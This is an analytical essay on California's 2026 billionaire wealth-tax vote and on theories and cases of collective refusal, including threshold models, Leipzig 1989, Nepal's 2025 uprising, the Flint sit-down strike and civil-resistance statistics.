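News reports gave very different totals for the campaign because they counted different things. Brin's committee, Building a Better California, put $229 million of its $333 million into Proposition 42 and a related measure, Proposition 41, according to Paviour's *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes*. Jefferson Public Radio counted $378.4 million from wealthy opponents, compared with $33.5 million for the yes campaign. Those two sums total about $412 million, close to the $425 million that the Los Angeles Times reported on election day for both sides of all three measures in *Billionaire tax ballot measure trails; California voters reject voter ID* (2026).

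A later Los Angeles Times article, *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026), put the total above $500 million, using filings up to 17 November. Late filings probably explain most of the increase, though money that passes from one committee to another can also be counted twice.

By contrast, a narrower count made the union seem well ahead, but only because it left out Brin's committee. By 2 August, committees formed specifically for Proposition 40 had reported $31.4 million in support and $11.3 million against (California Secretary of State, 2026).

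The rival measures also left the union short of money. According to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*, the union had to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures and had little left to answer advertisements claiming that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement savings.

### Taxes on high incomes that passed

The same electorate approved Proposition 3, which made permanent an extra tax on individual incomes above about $371,000. It had around 60 per cent of the vote in early counts, according to Ynetnews, which put its revenue at $5 billion to $15 billion a year. Over five years that would be $25 billion to $75 billion, comparable to many estimates of what the billionaire tax would raise.

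If about 60 per cent of voters supported Proposition 3 and 47 per cent supported Proposition 40, at least 13 per cent wanted to keep higher taxes on top earners but did not vote to tax billionaires' wealth. Unwillingness to tax the rich cannot explain their choice. There were enough of these voters to decide the result, since opponents won by less than six points.

Voters in Washington and Colorado also backed higher taxes on high incomes, and Colorado's new rate is 8.4 per cent above $1 million. People with high incomes can leave a state too. According to the Hoover guide, almost 1 per cent of affected households left California in the year after the 2012 tax rise, yet voters kept the tax. But these taxes differed from Proposition 40 in that they fell on income, the California tax already existed, and opponents in all three states spent far less. The comparison can't show which difference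 mattered most.

### Why a majority said no

Supporters of the billionaire tax blamed money for its defeat. Polls in August showed a majority for the tax, but a poll shortly before the election found 46 per cent in favour. Support for ballot measures often falls during a campaign, so the drop alone proves little. Proposition 3 is better evidence because it had almost no organised opposition, yet its support fell as advertisements attacked the billionaire tax and taxes in general. Tia Orr, who runs the union's state council, told the Los Angeles Times that unions spent $80 million to rescue it. But Proposition 41 lost despite its wealthy backers, although they stopped funding it in September.

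Fear that billionaires would leave influenced some voters. A technician quoted in ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) said, "I would like billionaires not to have as much money as they do", but he didn't believe the tax would work and planned to vote no. His position is close to Mann's pragmatic acceptance. In the late poll, 45 per cent of voters wanted to tax billionaires more to fund services, and 35 per cent thought it more important to keep them in the state. About a fifth chose neither, which was enough voters to decide the election.

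Other voters had reasonable doubts about the tax's design. A one-off tax would not pay for health care indefinitely, and the measure exempted its revenue from the rule that guarantees schools a share of the budget, which gave the teachers' union a reason to oppose it. Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care and usually sides with Democrats, also opposed it. But doubts about this design did not justify banning all others. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) pointed out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that Proposition 42 also stops Democrats who disliked the details of this tax from passing a better one. Newsom endorsed Proposition 42 anyway. Many ordinary voters may have been thinking about pensions instead, since its advertisements promised to protect them.

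John Matsusaka, an economist who studies direct democracy, said before the vote that money rarely changes people's core values but can exploit their uncertainty, especially when their own side is divided. This seems the best explanation of the result, because the threat of exit was real but its cost was uncertain, the tax had flaws, and opponents had the money to remind voters of the threat and the flaws every day. About seven in ten voters aged 65 or over voted no, while most voters under 30 voted yes. The age gap fits a campaign about retirement savings, though older people may have opposed the tax for other reasons.

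Some people accept large fortunes only because they have no alternative, and Proposition 42 makes it harder for them to find one. Even so, the union says it will put a wealth tax to voters again in 2028 if the state has not replaced the lost health funding.

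## How private discontent becomes open refusal

Resentment of large fortunes does their owners no harm as long as people keep it to themselves. California's voters had a secret ballot and a fixed date, so they could vote to tax billionaires without risk and without coordinating. Tenants who withhold rent, staff who walk out and crowds who defy a curfew can be punished, and each person has to guess whether the others will join in.

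### Why each person waits for the others

A tenant deciding whether to join a rent strike faces the same choice as the would-be rebel in Tullock's objection to theories of revolution. She risks eviction if she refuses to pay, but if the others win a lower rent without her, she gets it anyway. The economist Mancur Olson had described this free-rider problem in general terms in 1965.

Organisers can reduce free riding by giving something only to people who take part, as unions do with strike pay. Each refusal makes the next one safer, because a landlord can evict ten tenants much more easily than 900, but it may also make the next one less necessary. Economists call actions "strategic complements" if they encourage others to do the same and "strategic substitutes" if they discourage them. Most theories of sudden revolt assume that refusals are complements.

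### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others she must see acting before she will join them. At that number, she begins to have more to gain than to lose by joining. People with more to lose have higher thresholds. For example, Granovetter expected untenured teachers to wait for more colleagues to commit to a strike than tenured teachers would.

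He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person at 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person at 2 sees two and joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. He then replaced the person at 1 with someone at 2. The first person still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins him.

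In general, if F(x) is the share of people with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. In the original crowd this happens only when 100 per cent have joined, but in the altered crowd it happens at 1 per cent. The average threshold rose only from 49.50 to 49.51, which no opinion poll would detect. Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. Similarly, a workforce may be quiet only because one person's threshold is slightly too high for a strike to spread.

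People do not follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes acted too early or held back too long, in about 3 per cent of decisions on average. In one test, thresholds clustered around 25 in groups of 100. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups mobilised nearly everyone and the rest failed. With occasional errors, all the groups eventually mobilised everyone. Errors also helped groups in which everybody was keen but nobody wanted to go first, because sooner or later somebody started by mistake.

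In groups of 1,000, errors worked even faster, but groups of ten remained unpredictable. One missing person is therefore less likely to prevent a mass movement than Granovetter's example suggests, though one absence could easily prevent a strike in a small workshop. However, the simulated people could drop out again without penalty, whereas a worker who walks out alone by mistake may not get her job back.

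### Views that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that one does not hold in private, because of social or political pressure. Each person who does this makes the opposition look smaller, which gives others a reason to keep quiet too. But if a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few people may speak out and encourage others to do the same, and a government that seemed secure can quickly lose its support.

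Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that a few weeks before Russia's February 1917 revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. To predict a revolution, forecasters would need to know people's thresholds, but the pressure that keeps people quiet in public also affects what they tell pollsters, and many may not know what they would do until they have to decide. Kuran's theory therefore explains why revolutions surprise people, but it can't predict when one will happen.

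After a government falls, people have good reason to exaggerate how long they had opposed it, so better evidence of hidden discontent comes from asking them beforehand in a way that protects them. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, did this with almost 1,600 students in Hong Kong in 2016. Half answered sensitive questions directly. The others said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. About 22 per cent openly supported violence in pursuit of political rights, but the list method gave an estimate of about 39 per cent. The two methods gave similar results for three other views, including support for independence from China, which nearly half of the students openly endorsed. The students seem to have hidden their support for violence but been frank about other dangerous opinions.

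Americans already voice their doubts about the rich fairly openly, since fewer than one in five of Kuziemko and colleagues' respondents said the rich deserved their income. Preference falsification is probably more common among people who depend on a particular owner, such as his employees. Most other people who resent large fortunes know that others share their resentment, but not whether those others would act on it.

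### Knowing what others know

Common knowledge is a fact that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Michael Chwe showed in 1999 why people who are willing to act may not do so without it. In his model, as summarised in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, each person has a threshold, which is how many others must act before they will. People act only if they are sure that enough others will, and they know the thresholds only of people who have told them.

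Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara would each strike only if all three did. Ben has talked to both of the others and knows that all three are willing, but Ana and Cara have never talked to each other. Neither of them knows that the other is willing, so both go to work. Ben can predict this, so he goes to work too. If all three met together and said the same things, they would all strike.

A public meeting can lead to open refusal when a series of private conversations cannot, because everyone who attends sees who else is listening. A ruler or employer can tolerate a lot of private complaint if he can prevent people from gathering.

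### How the risk of refusing decides the outcome

Granovetter's rioters act one after another, but people often have to decide at about the same time. Suppose an order, such as a government or a landlord's claim to rent, falls if at least a share k of people refuse to cooperate. Each person who refuses loses c whether or not the order falls, and gains 1 if it does. People who cooperate get nothing either way.

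If k is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows exactly what it is, there are two possible outcomes. People will do what they expect everyone else to do, so the order falls if they expect refusal and survives if they expect obedience. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced "global games", in which each person receives slightly different information, and this can leave only one outcome.

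Suppose each person has her own slightly inaccurate estimate of k and refuses if it is low enough. Consider someone whose estimate is exactly on the borderline. She has no idea whether her estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so as far as she knows, the share of people who refuse is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it reaches k is therefore 1 − k, and she can expect this from refusing:

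(1 − k) − c

Because she is undecided, this must equal zero, so the borderline is at k = 1 − c. People with lower estimates refuse and people with higher ones obey. As the errors shrink towards zero, everyone's estimate approaches the true k. The order then falls if k is below 1 − c and survives if k is above it.

| Cost of refusing, c | Order falls if k is below | If half must refuse | Each person's net gain if all refuse |
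|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | It falls | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | It survives | 0.2 |

Raising the penalty for refusing from 0.3 to 0.8 saves every order whose collapse requires between 20 and 70 per cent of people to refuse, even though everyone would still be better off if they all refused. Almost nobody then refuses, so the government has hardly anyone to punish. A state that could identify every refuser, perhaps with AI surveillance, might therefore protect itself by punishing very few people.

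The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that everyone faces the same punishment and the same gain, decides at the same moment and makes independent errors. It also assumes that only people who refuse receive the gain, which removes the free-rider problem. If refusers were punished only when they failed, the borderline would be 1/(1 + c), or 77 and 56 per cent in the two cases, so harsher punishment would make less difference. Finally, the model assumes that there is no precise public news about k. If everyone hears the same reliable report, and knows that everyone else has heard it, both outcomes can become possible again. Nobody can measure k or c for a real government, so the model is more useful for comparing situations than for predicting a revolt.

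### Leipzig on Mondays

On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig, East Germany, with banners calling for "an open country with free people", according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Nine weeks later, on 6 November, more than 300,000 demonstrated in the city.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations that took place in Leipzig in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interpreted them as an "informational cascade", in which people got new information about the regime from each public turnout. Lohmann thought that people compared each turnout with what they had expected and paid attention to who came. A bystander learned very little from a march by well-known dissidents, but if thousands of moderate people joined them,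 he learned that discontent was widespread. Her theory also allows for protests to decline suddenly, because even a huge crowd can discourage people who had expected a bigger one.

East Germans had good reason to be afraid, because Soviet troops had crushed an uprising there in 1953. But the Soviet Union was no longer likely to intervene, and each Monday without shooting suggested that the next would be safe too. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a book co-written by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, emphasises that no group organised the gathering of 9 October and that the authorities did not try to break it up. The regular time and place let people meet in large numbers without a leader telling them where to go.

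Lohmann reviewed the book and questioned its theory and data. In his reply, Opp criticised her model as unrealistic and used surveys from 1990 to argue that protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. If so, they may have protested instead of free riding partly because they overestimated what taking part could achieve. But they answered the surveys after they had won, and may have remembered being more hopeful than they were. Researchers also tend to study movements that succeeded, so they rarely record what people believed before protests that failed.

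### The Hong Kong students who stayed at home

Cantoni and colleagues avoided both problems by studying a march before it took place. Supporters of democracy in Hong Kong marched every year on 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. The true figure was 17 per cent. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students, and two weeks afterwards they asked all the students whether they had gone.

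Students who had guessed too low learned that the march was more popular than they had thought, while those who had guessed too high learned that it was less popular. The table gives the share of each group who marched, with numbers of students calculated from the published percentages.

| First guess | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) | −2.1 points |
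| Too high | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) | +6.4 points |

Learning that more people planned to march made students 2.1 percentage points less likely to go, while learning that fewer did made them 6.4 points more likely to. In this case, protesting was a strategic substitute. The evidence for the increase is much stronger than for the fall, which is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the percentages would have changed noticeably if a few had decided differently.

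Cantoni and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some students may have stayed at home because they thought the march would be big enough without them, which is free riding. Others may have feared that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Joining a small march may also be a better way to show friends how committed you are. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be low did have more politically extreme friends than the other marchers.

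The 2016 march was one of a long series, in a city that still protected the right to protest. A student who missed it could go the next year, and the risk was low enough that a bigger crowd did not make her much safer. As Cantoni and colleagues acknowledge, a large turnout may encourage people more when they have a single chance to overthrow a dictator, so the experiment doesn't refute the usual account of Leipzig. Consumer boycotts and petitions against rich owners look more like Hong Kong in 2016, so organisers who boast about their support may give people an excuse to leave the work to others. A strike in which workers could lose their jobs is closer to Leipzig, because they need to know that they won't be alone.

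### Nepal's "nepo kids"

In September 2025, young people in Nepal brought down their government in two days, partly out of anger at the wealth of political families. They had started a viral online campaign about "Nepo Kids" that contrasted the luxuries enjoyed by politicians' children with the lives of ordinary Nepalis. *Gen Z stands up to expose corruption in Nepal* (Global Voices, 2025) describes the campaign. Most people already knew that politicians were corrupt, but now they saw the same evidence at the same time and could see how many others were sharing it. The families were also easy to condemn because people believed their money came from public office rather than from selling things that customers chose to buy.

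The government then banned Facebook and other major platforms. The ban took away the protesters' main means of communication, but it also gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day. On 8 September, thousands marched against it, many with placards about "nepo kids", according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s Gen Z uprising explained* (2025). Police shot into the crowds. A timeline in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The 2025 Gen Z Uprising in Nepal* records 14 deaths by 3.30 p.m. and 19 by early evening. The home minister resigned at 8 p.m., and the government lifted the ban at 11.25 p.m.

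By then, lifting the ban was not enough to stop the protests. They broke out across the country the next morning despite curfews, a crowd set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Caixin's *How a Social Media Ban Sparked Nepal’s ‘Gen Z’ Revolution* (2025) put the death toll at more than 30. In the simple global game, shooting protesters makes refusing more dangerous and should keep people at home. In Nepal the protests spread, probably because the killings also made more people want the government gone and expect others to feel the same. The model leaves out this effect because it treats the gain from success as fixed.

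By late March 2026, Balendra Shah, a former mayor of Kathmandu, was Nepal's new prime minister. His government set up a commission to investigate the assets of people who had held public office since 2005–06. In June, the opposition politician Gagan Thapa objected that the government had created the commission without first establishing a legal framework, according to Peoples' Review's *Gagan questions govt's approach to asset probe* (2026). By July, more than 13,000 officials had declared what they owned, but the Supreme Court then issued two interim orders that stopped the investigation. The Kathmandu Post's *Legal uncertainty grounds Nepal asset probe* (2026) reported in December that the commission had been unable to do its main work for four months, with about 2,000 complaints and nearly 30,000 potential cases waiting. A crowd can frighten a prime minister into resigning, but transferring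 property lawfully requires investigators, registrars and judges, any of whom can delay it.

The commission targeted politicians and senior officials, and the new government has been trying to attract private investors. NDTV's *नेपाल में जमीन खरीदना आसान होगा, बालेन सरकार बदलेगी नियम* reports that the finance ministry published a 25-point plan to let Nepalis abroad invest and buy property on the same terms as residents, and to stop treating business decisions made in good faith as crimes. Shah's government needs investment and jobs as much as Oli's did, so private owners still have the structural power that Lindblom described.

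Some politically connected owners may still lose property through the courts. Nepal's anti-corruption agency has charged former prime minister Madhav Kumar Nepal and 96 others over a swap of state land and wants the court to confiscate the plots, according to UA.News' *Former Nepal PM charged in land swap case*. He has denied wrongdoing. The agency had already charged him in another land case in June 2025, three months before the uprising, so it might well have brought the new case anyway.

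## Which kinds of refusal impose costs on owners

Nepal's protesters brought down a prime minister in two days but left most private fortunes intact. Refusal hurts owners only if they need something from the people who refuse and can't quickly get it from someone else. Writers since the sixteenth century have argued that the powerful always need the people below them. Critics reply that the powerful often need only some of those people and can replace many of the rest.

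### Obedience as the source of power

Around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie, a law student of about eighteen, wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* to understand why whole nations serve a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on his subjects to spy, fight and farm for him. La Boétie concluded that if they stopped supporting him, he would fall like a colossus without its pedestal, and nobody would need to attack him.

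La Boétie thought refusal required only the wish to be free, as if a million frightened individuals could decide as one person. Later in the essay, he gave a more useful account of who keeps a tyrant in power. He thought palace guards were mostly for show. Five or six close associates share in the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more owe their posts to the six hundred. On this account, a ruler can ignore refusal by a great many peasants but not by his treasurer. An owner likewise cannot ignore refusal by what Beetham calls his most significant subordinates.

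About two centuries later, Hume made the same argument in *Of the First Principles of Government*, with less scorn for the governed. He wrote that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the many are always stronger than the few. A sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his own guards. Hume listed three opinions that support governments: that the government serves the public interest, that the rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He thought fear was secondary. One man's strength doesn't reach far, so people fear a tyrant because they presume that others will obey him.

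The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a theory of how nonviolent struggle succeeds. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who help him, their skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, including punishment, since somebody has to carry it out. An earlier book, *Social Power and Political Freedom*, counts a ruler's paid helpers and agents among the people who can withdraw support. Sharp thought refusal weakens a ruler in proportion to how many people refuse, how many institutions join them, and how much the ruler depends on them. He also thought people without independent organisations, such as churches or unions, rarely succeed, because the ruler can deal with them one at a time.

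### When the powerful don't need the people who refuse

Two of Sharp's early reviewers, Lipsitz and Kritzer, objected in 1975 that some rulers want land or minerals rather than subjects. *Gene Sharp's theory of power* (McGuinness, 1993) summarises their argument. A ruler can kill or expel the inhabitants of a thinly populated territory and take its minerals. An occupier with enough people of his own can hold even a crowded country without local help. Either ruler still needs his own soldiers to obey, but this gives the victims no power because they can't withdraw the soldiers' consent.

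Owners often don't depend on the people who resist them. A company that wants to dig a mine needs the villagers living above it to leave, and their refusal to work for it does the company no harm if it never meant to hire them. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, noted that all the employees of a factory could in principle walk out and start producing somewhere else. In practice they would need premises and machines that belong to other people, the police would evict them if they took any, and their old employer could usually recruit a new workforce. Martin thought Sharp had divided the world too neatly into rulers and subjects, and so had little to say about capitalism, in which many workers are exploited but also live better than their parents did. He still considered Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he preferred as explanations, because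 they could use it to decide what to do.

Sharp could reply that he allowed for all this by making a ruler's dependence one of his three conditions. That answers the objection, but it means the claim "all power rests on obedience" predicts very little until someone works out whose obedience a particular owner needs and what he would have to pay to get it from other people.

### Six ways to refuse

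| Who refuses | What the owner loses | How he can get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Output while the strike lasts | Hire others, sell from stock, move production |
| Tenants and borrowers | Income, and perhaps the means to pay his own lenders | Evict or repossess, then find someone new |
| Customers | Sales and reputation | Find other customers |
| Taxpayers | Usually nothing directly | The government can fine them or deduct the tax from wages |
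| Voters | Whatever a new law takes | Campaign, sue or leave |
| Police and officials | The ability to enforce any claim | Appeal to their superiors, or hire guards |

Refusal to pay rent or debts can leave owners unable to meet their own costs even when most people still pay, because many owners are borrowers too. Suppose a landlord collects 100 in rent, pays 60 to his bank and 25 for upkeep, and keeps 15. If a fifth of his tenants stop paying, he has 80 coming in and 85 going out. He can evict and replace them only if a court orders the eviction, bailiffs carry it out and other people are willing to move in. Irish tenants in the nineteenth century tried to prevent all three.

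Boycotts are easy to join but hard to make effective. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and concluded that they hurt companies mainly through bad publicity, which worries investors, rather than through lost sales. Even a large drop in sales may not make the owner poorer. Kenneth Gillingham and three other Yale economists estimated in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025) that Musk's politics had reduced Tesla's American sales by at least a million cars between October 2022 and April 2025. His fortune has still grown by hundreds of billions of dollars since then, because it depends on investors' expectations and much of it is in another company.

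Tax refusal puts pressure on the government rather than on owners. Employees can seldom refuse, because employers in most rich countries deduct income tax before paying wages. Refusal becomes practical when the government has to bill each person. In 1989 and 1990, Britain replaced a local property tax with a flat charge on almost every adult, known as the poll tax. Millions of people didn't pay. The government abandoned the poll tax and in 1993 introduced a tax that again rose with the value of the home.

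Voters give up almost nothing by voting, and an owner can change electorates only by moving. But a vote takes effect only through officials, so it depends on the last group in the table. In 1892, steelworkers at Homestead in Pennsylvania fought off some 300 private guards hired by the Carnegie company to take back its mill. Only the state's governor could supply enough force to win. He sent thousands of militiamen, and the mill reopened with replacement workers.

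### Why ten workers can matter more than a hundred

Strikes differ greatly in how much they cost owners. The usual starting point is the distinction between two kinds of worker power that the sociologist Erik Olin Wright drew in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). "Associational" power comes from organisations that workers build, such as unions and parties. "Structural" power comes from workers' position in the economy, whether or not they have organised. Beverly Silver, another sociologist, divided structural power in two, as the journal International Socialism explains. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers can't easily replace them, because their skills are scarce or jobs are plentiful. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping their part of production would halt much other work.

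The effect of the second kind depends heavily on which workers refuse. Suppose a factory has ten stages with ten workers at each, and its output is limited by whichever stage has the fewest people. If ten workers strike, output falls by 10 per cent when one leaves each stage, but to zero when all ten leave the same stage. Stocks of finished parts would delay the effect, which is why employers build them up when they expect a strike.

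Such workers need not be especially skilled. The American labour economist John Dunlop, who dealt with unofficial strikes as a government administrator during the Second World War, wrote in 1949 that a strategic position "is not identical with skill", according to New Politics' *In search of worker strategy*. The driver of the only lorry to the port may have learned the job in a week, but an employer could train a replacement just as fast. Workers who hold a strategic position but are easy to replace can therefore make a strong threat only for a short time.

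Wright also doubted that workers' power always costs owners money. Moderately strong unions raise wages and limit what managers can decide. But he argued that unions above some threshold of strength can benefit owners too, by organising training that no single company would pay for or by getting workers to accept new technology in return for job security. If he is right, owners have most reason to fight unions that are strong enough to disrupt production but too weak to make agreements that hold.

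### Coal, oil and the narrow channel

In *Carbon democracy* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that fuel once gave an entire class of workers this kind of position. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries got most of their energy from a small number of coalfields, and the coal moved along a few railways and canals and through a few ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore interrupt the supply by refusing to work. Miners also worked in pairs in separate underground chambers, where foremen seldom saw them and they made most of their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. After strikes in the German coalfields in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II dropped Bismarck's hard line on social policy and supported labour reforms. In March 1890, about 260,000 people in the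 mines of England and Wales stopped work at the same time.

Oil comes out of the ground under pressure, needs fewer workers than coal, and travels through pipelines or in tankers that can change course. Mitchell concluded that the switch from coal to oil weakened labour. Smith-Nonini and Nonini (2014), in *Fueling the neoliberal turn*, argue that unions should therefore study which points in production they can still block. Some powerful people did consider strikes when they chose fuels. Morris (2017), in *McJihad*, reports that after the stoppages of 1911 and 1912, Winston Churchill, who was moving the British navy from coal to oil, called the general strike a factor to be dealt with. But oil also made warships faster and easier to refuel, so the navy had good reasons to switch even without labour unrest.

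Mitchell's contrast between coal and oil is too sharp. In 1926, British miners stopped digging coal and transport workers struck in support, but they lost. The government had spent months stockpiling coal and preparing emergency transport. The wider strike ended after nine days, and the miners gave up later that year. Oil workers have sometimes had great power. In late 1978, a strike by tens of thousands of them cut Iran's output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million and helped to bring down the Shah. When much of Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in December 2002, output fell by an even larger proportion, but President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees and stayed in office. He had an army that obeyed him and enough staff willing to restart the wells, while the Shah had been losing both by late 1978.

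Borretti, a software engineer, argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and illiterate to coordinate. Podcasters lack power because nothing would happen if they all went on strike. Services make up about four-fifths of the French economy, yet strikers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country, so Borretti suggests that office workers have benefited from the bargaining power of lorry drivers and dockers. He admits that this would be hard to disprove. His argument also neglects services that people miss within hours, such as payments and hospitals.

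### Flint, 1936–37

The sit-down strike at General Motors combined several kinds of leverage. GM was the largest industrial company in the United States, and it had kept unions out partly by using an extensive network of spies. The United Auto Workers (UAW), a young union, had signed up only a minority of GM's employees. But union organisers knew that perhaps three-quarters of GM's production depended on body parts from just two plants, one in Cleveland and one in Flint, Michigan, called Fisher Body No. 1.

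On 30 December 1936, workers in Flint began sit-down strikes at Fisher Body No. 1 and the smaller No. 2. Those in No. 1 acted after hearing that the company was moving out the dies, the heavy steel moulds that shaped the body panels. By staying inside, they kept the dies in Flint, kept replacement workers out, and made it hard for anyone to evict them without a fight among expensive machines.

On 2 January, at GM's request, county judge Edward Black ordered the strikers to leave. The union then discovered that Black owned more than 3,000 GM shares, worth about $220,000. This made the order an embarrassment, and nobody enforced it. On 11 January, the company turned off the heating in Fisher Body No. 2 and guards blocked food deliveries. City police attacked with tear gas and guns. The strikers drove them off with fire hoses and car-door hinges, and more than a dozen strikers were shot.

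Frank Murphy, who had been governor of Michigan for eleven days, sent in the National Guard, the state's part-time soldiers. He ordered them to keep the two sides apart and not to clear the plants. The two sides agreed to a truce a few days later, but it collapsed when the union learned that GM also planned to negotiate with a rival group of employees who opposed the strike.

The union next needed to stop production at Chevrolet, GM's best-selling make. On 1 February, its members started a disturbance at Chevrolet Plant No. 9, which drew the company's guards, while others took Plant No. 4, where GM made all of Chevrolet's engines. The next day a second judge, Paul Gadola, ordered everyone to leave the Fisher plants by the afternoon of 3 February or face a $15 million penalty. The strikers stayed, and on 5 February Gadola authorised their arrest. The sheriff, who had far too few deputies,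 asked Murphy for soldiers. Murphy told him to wait while negotiations continued.

Murphy thought the occupation was unlawful, and he warned the union's chief negotiator, John L. Lewis, that he would eventually have to uphold the court's order. But he did not want a massacre, and while he delayed, GM was making almost no cars. On 11 February, after 44 days, the company gave in. It recognised the UAW as the representative of the union's members, dropped its court case and took the strikers back. It also promised Murphy that for six months it would not bargain with any rival organisation in the 17 plants that had been on strike, unless he agreed.

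The usual estimate is that GM lost production of 280,000 cars worth $175 million, or about $4 million a day. Some of those sales were only postponed, and the company still made a profit of almost $200 million in 1937. The owners kept all their shares and their legal title to the plants, but they could not use the plants for six weeks because the one official with enough soldiers chose not to send them in.

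Events elsewhere that month suggest that much depended on Murphy. Workers at Fansteel, a metals company near Chicago, occupied two buildings on 17 February. Deputies and police used tear gas to clear them out nine days later, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that the company had been entitled to fire them. Murphy lost the next election, in 1938.

By then sit-downs had spread to other workplaces. UAW membership rose from under 100,000 at the end of the strike to around 400,000 by the autumn. Arrighi and Silver report in *Labor Movements and Capital Migration* that 167,210 people took part in 170 workplace occupations in March 1937 alone, the month GM signed its first contract with the union. Within a year there had been 477 sit-downs involving 400,000 people. Strikers made substantial gains in more than half of the 1937 sit-downs and reached a compromise in another 30 per cent. US Steel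 agreed to bargain without facing a strike.

French workers had done something similar on a larger scale in the early summer of 1936. About a million went on strike, most of them inside their workplaces, and they won an average pay rise of 12 per cent and a 40-hour week. Rising prices wiped out the pay rise within two years, and employers soon regained control of the factories. Arrighi and Silver argue that the American movement had greater staying power because mass production let a few people stop a whole plant and because employers had fewer people left on farms to recruit as replacements. After the war, American companies opened more factories abroad, which weakened unions at home. But those factories gave European workers the same kind of leverage, which they used in the strikes of the late 1960s. Moving production can therefore take years to work and may only postpone the problem.

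### What mass campaigns have achieved

The best-known attempt to measure how often refusal works is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mainly to size, since many more people can join a boycott or a march than a guerrilla army. A larger movement is also more likely to include relatives and friends of the police.

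These rates probably overstate how often nonviolence succeeds. Historians notice a small armed rebellion more readily than a small peaceful movement that the police broke up in its first week, so some nonviolent failures may be missing from the data. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government already looks weak. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences statistically, but they couldn't rule them out entirely because nobody can assign methods of revolt at random.

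Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population, equivalent to about 12 million people in the United States, was actively taking part at its peak. Activists began to call this the 3.5 per cent rule, but Chenoweth has since warned against treating it as a rule. Chenoweth counts at least two exceptions, a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, in which more than 6 per cent of the population may have taken part. Saudi Arabia sent troops to help Bahrain's government, and the protesters could not withdraw the cooperation of Saudi soldiers, which is close to the case that Lipsitz and Kritzer described. Few campaigns have reached 3.5 per cent, and most successful ones did not. High participation may also be a result of success rather than its cause, since people join movements that already seem to be winning.

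Counting participants also leaves out who they are. Iran's striking oil workers were only about one in a thousand Iranians, but they deprived the Shah's government of more money than a much larger crowd of shopkeepers could have.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent in the decade after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse still, at 8 per cent. Average peak participation had halved, from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population. Chenoweth suggested that governments had become better at dividing and outlasting their opponents, and that movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations, which are quick to arrange online, and too little on strikes and other refusals that impose costs on the other side. The second explanation fits the evidence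 on leverage well, but Chenoweth had not tested it.

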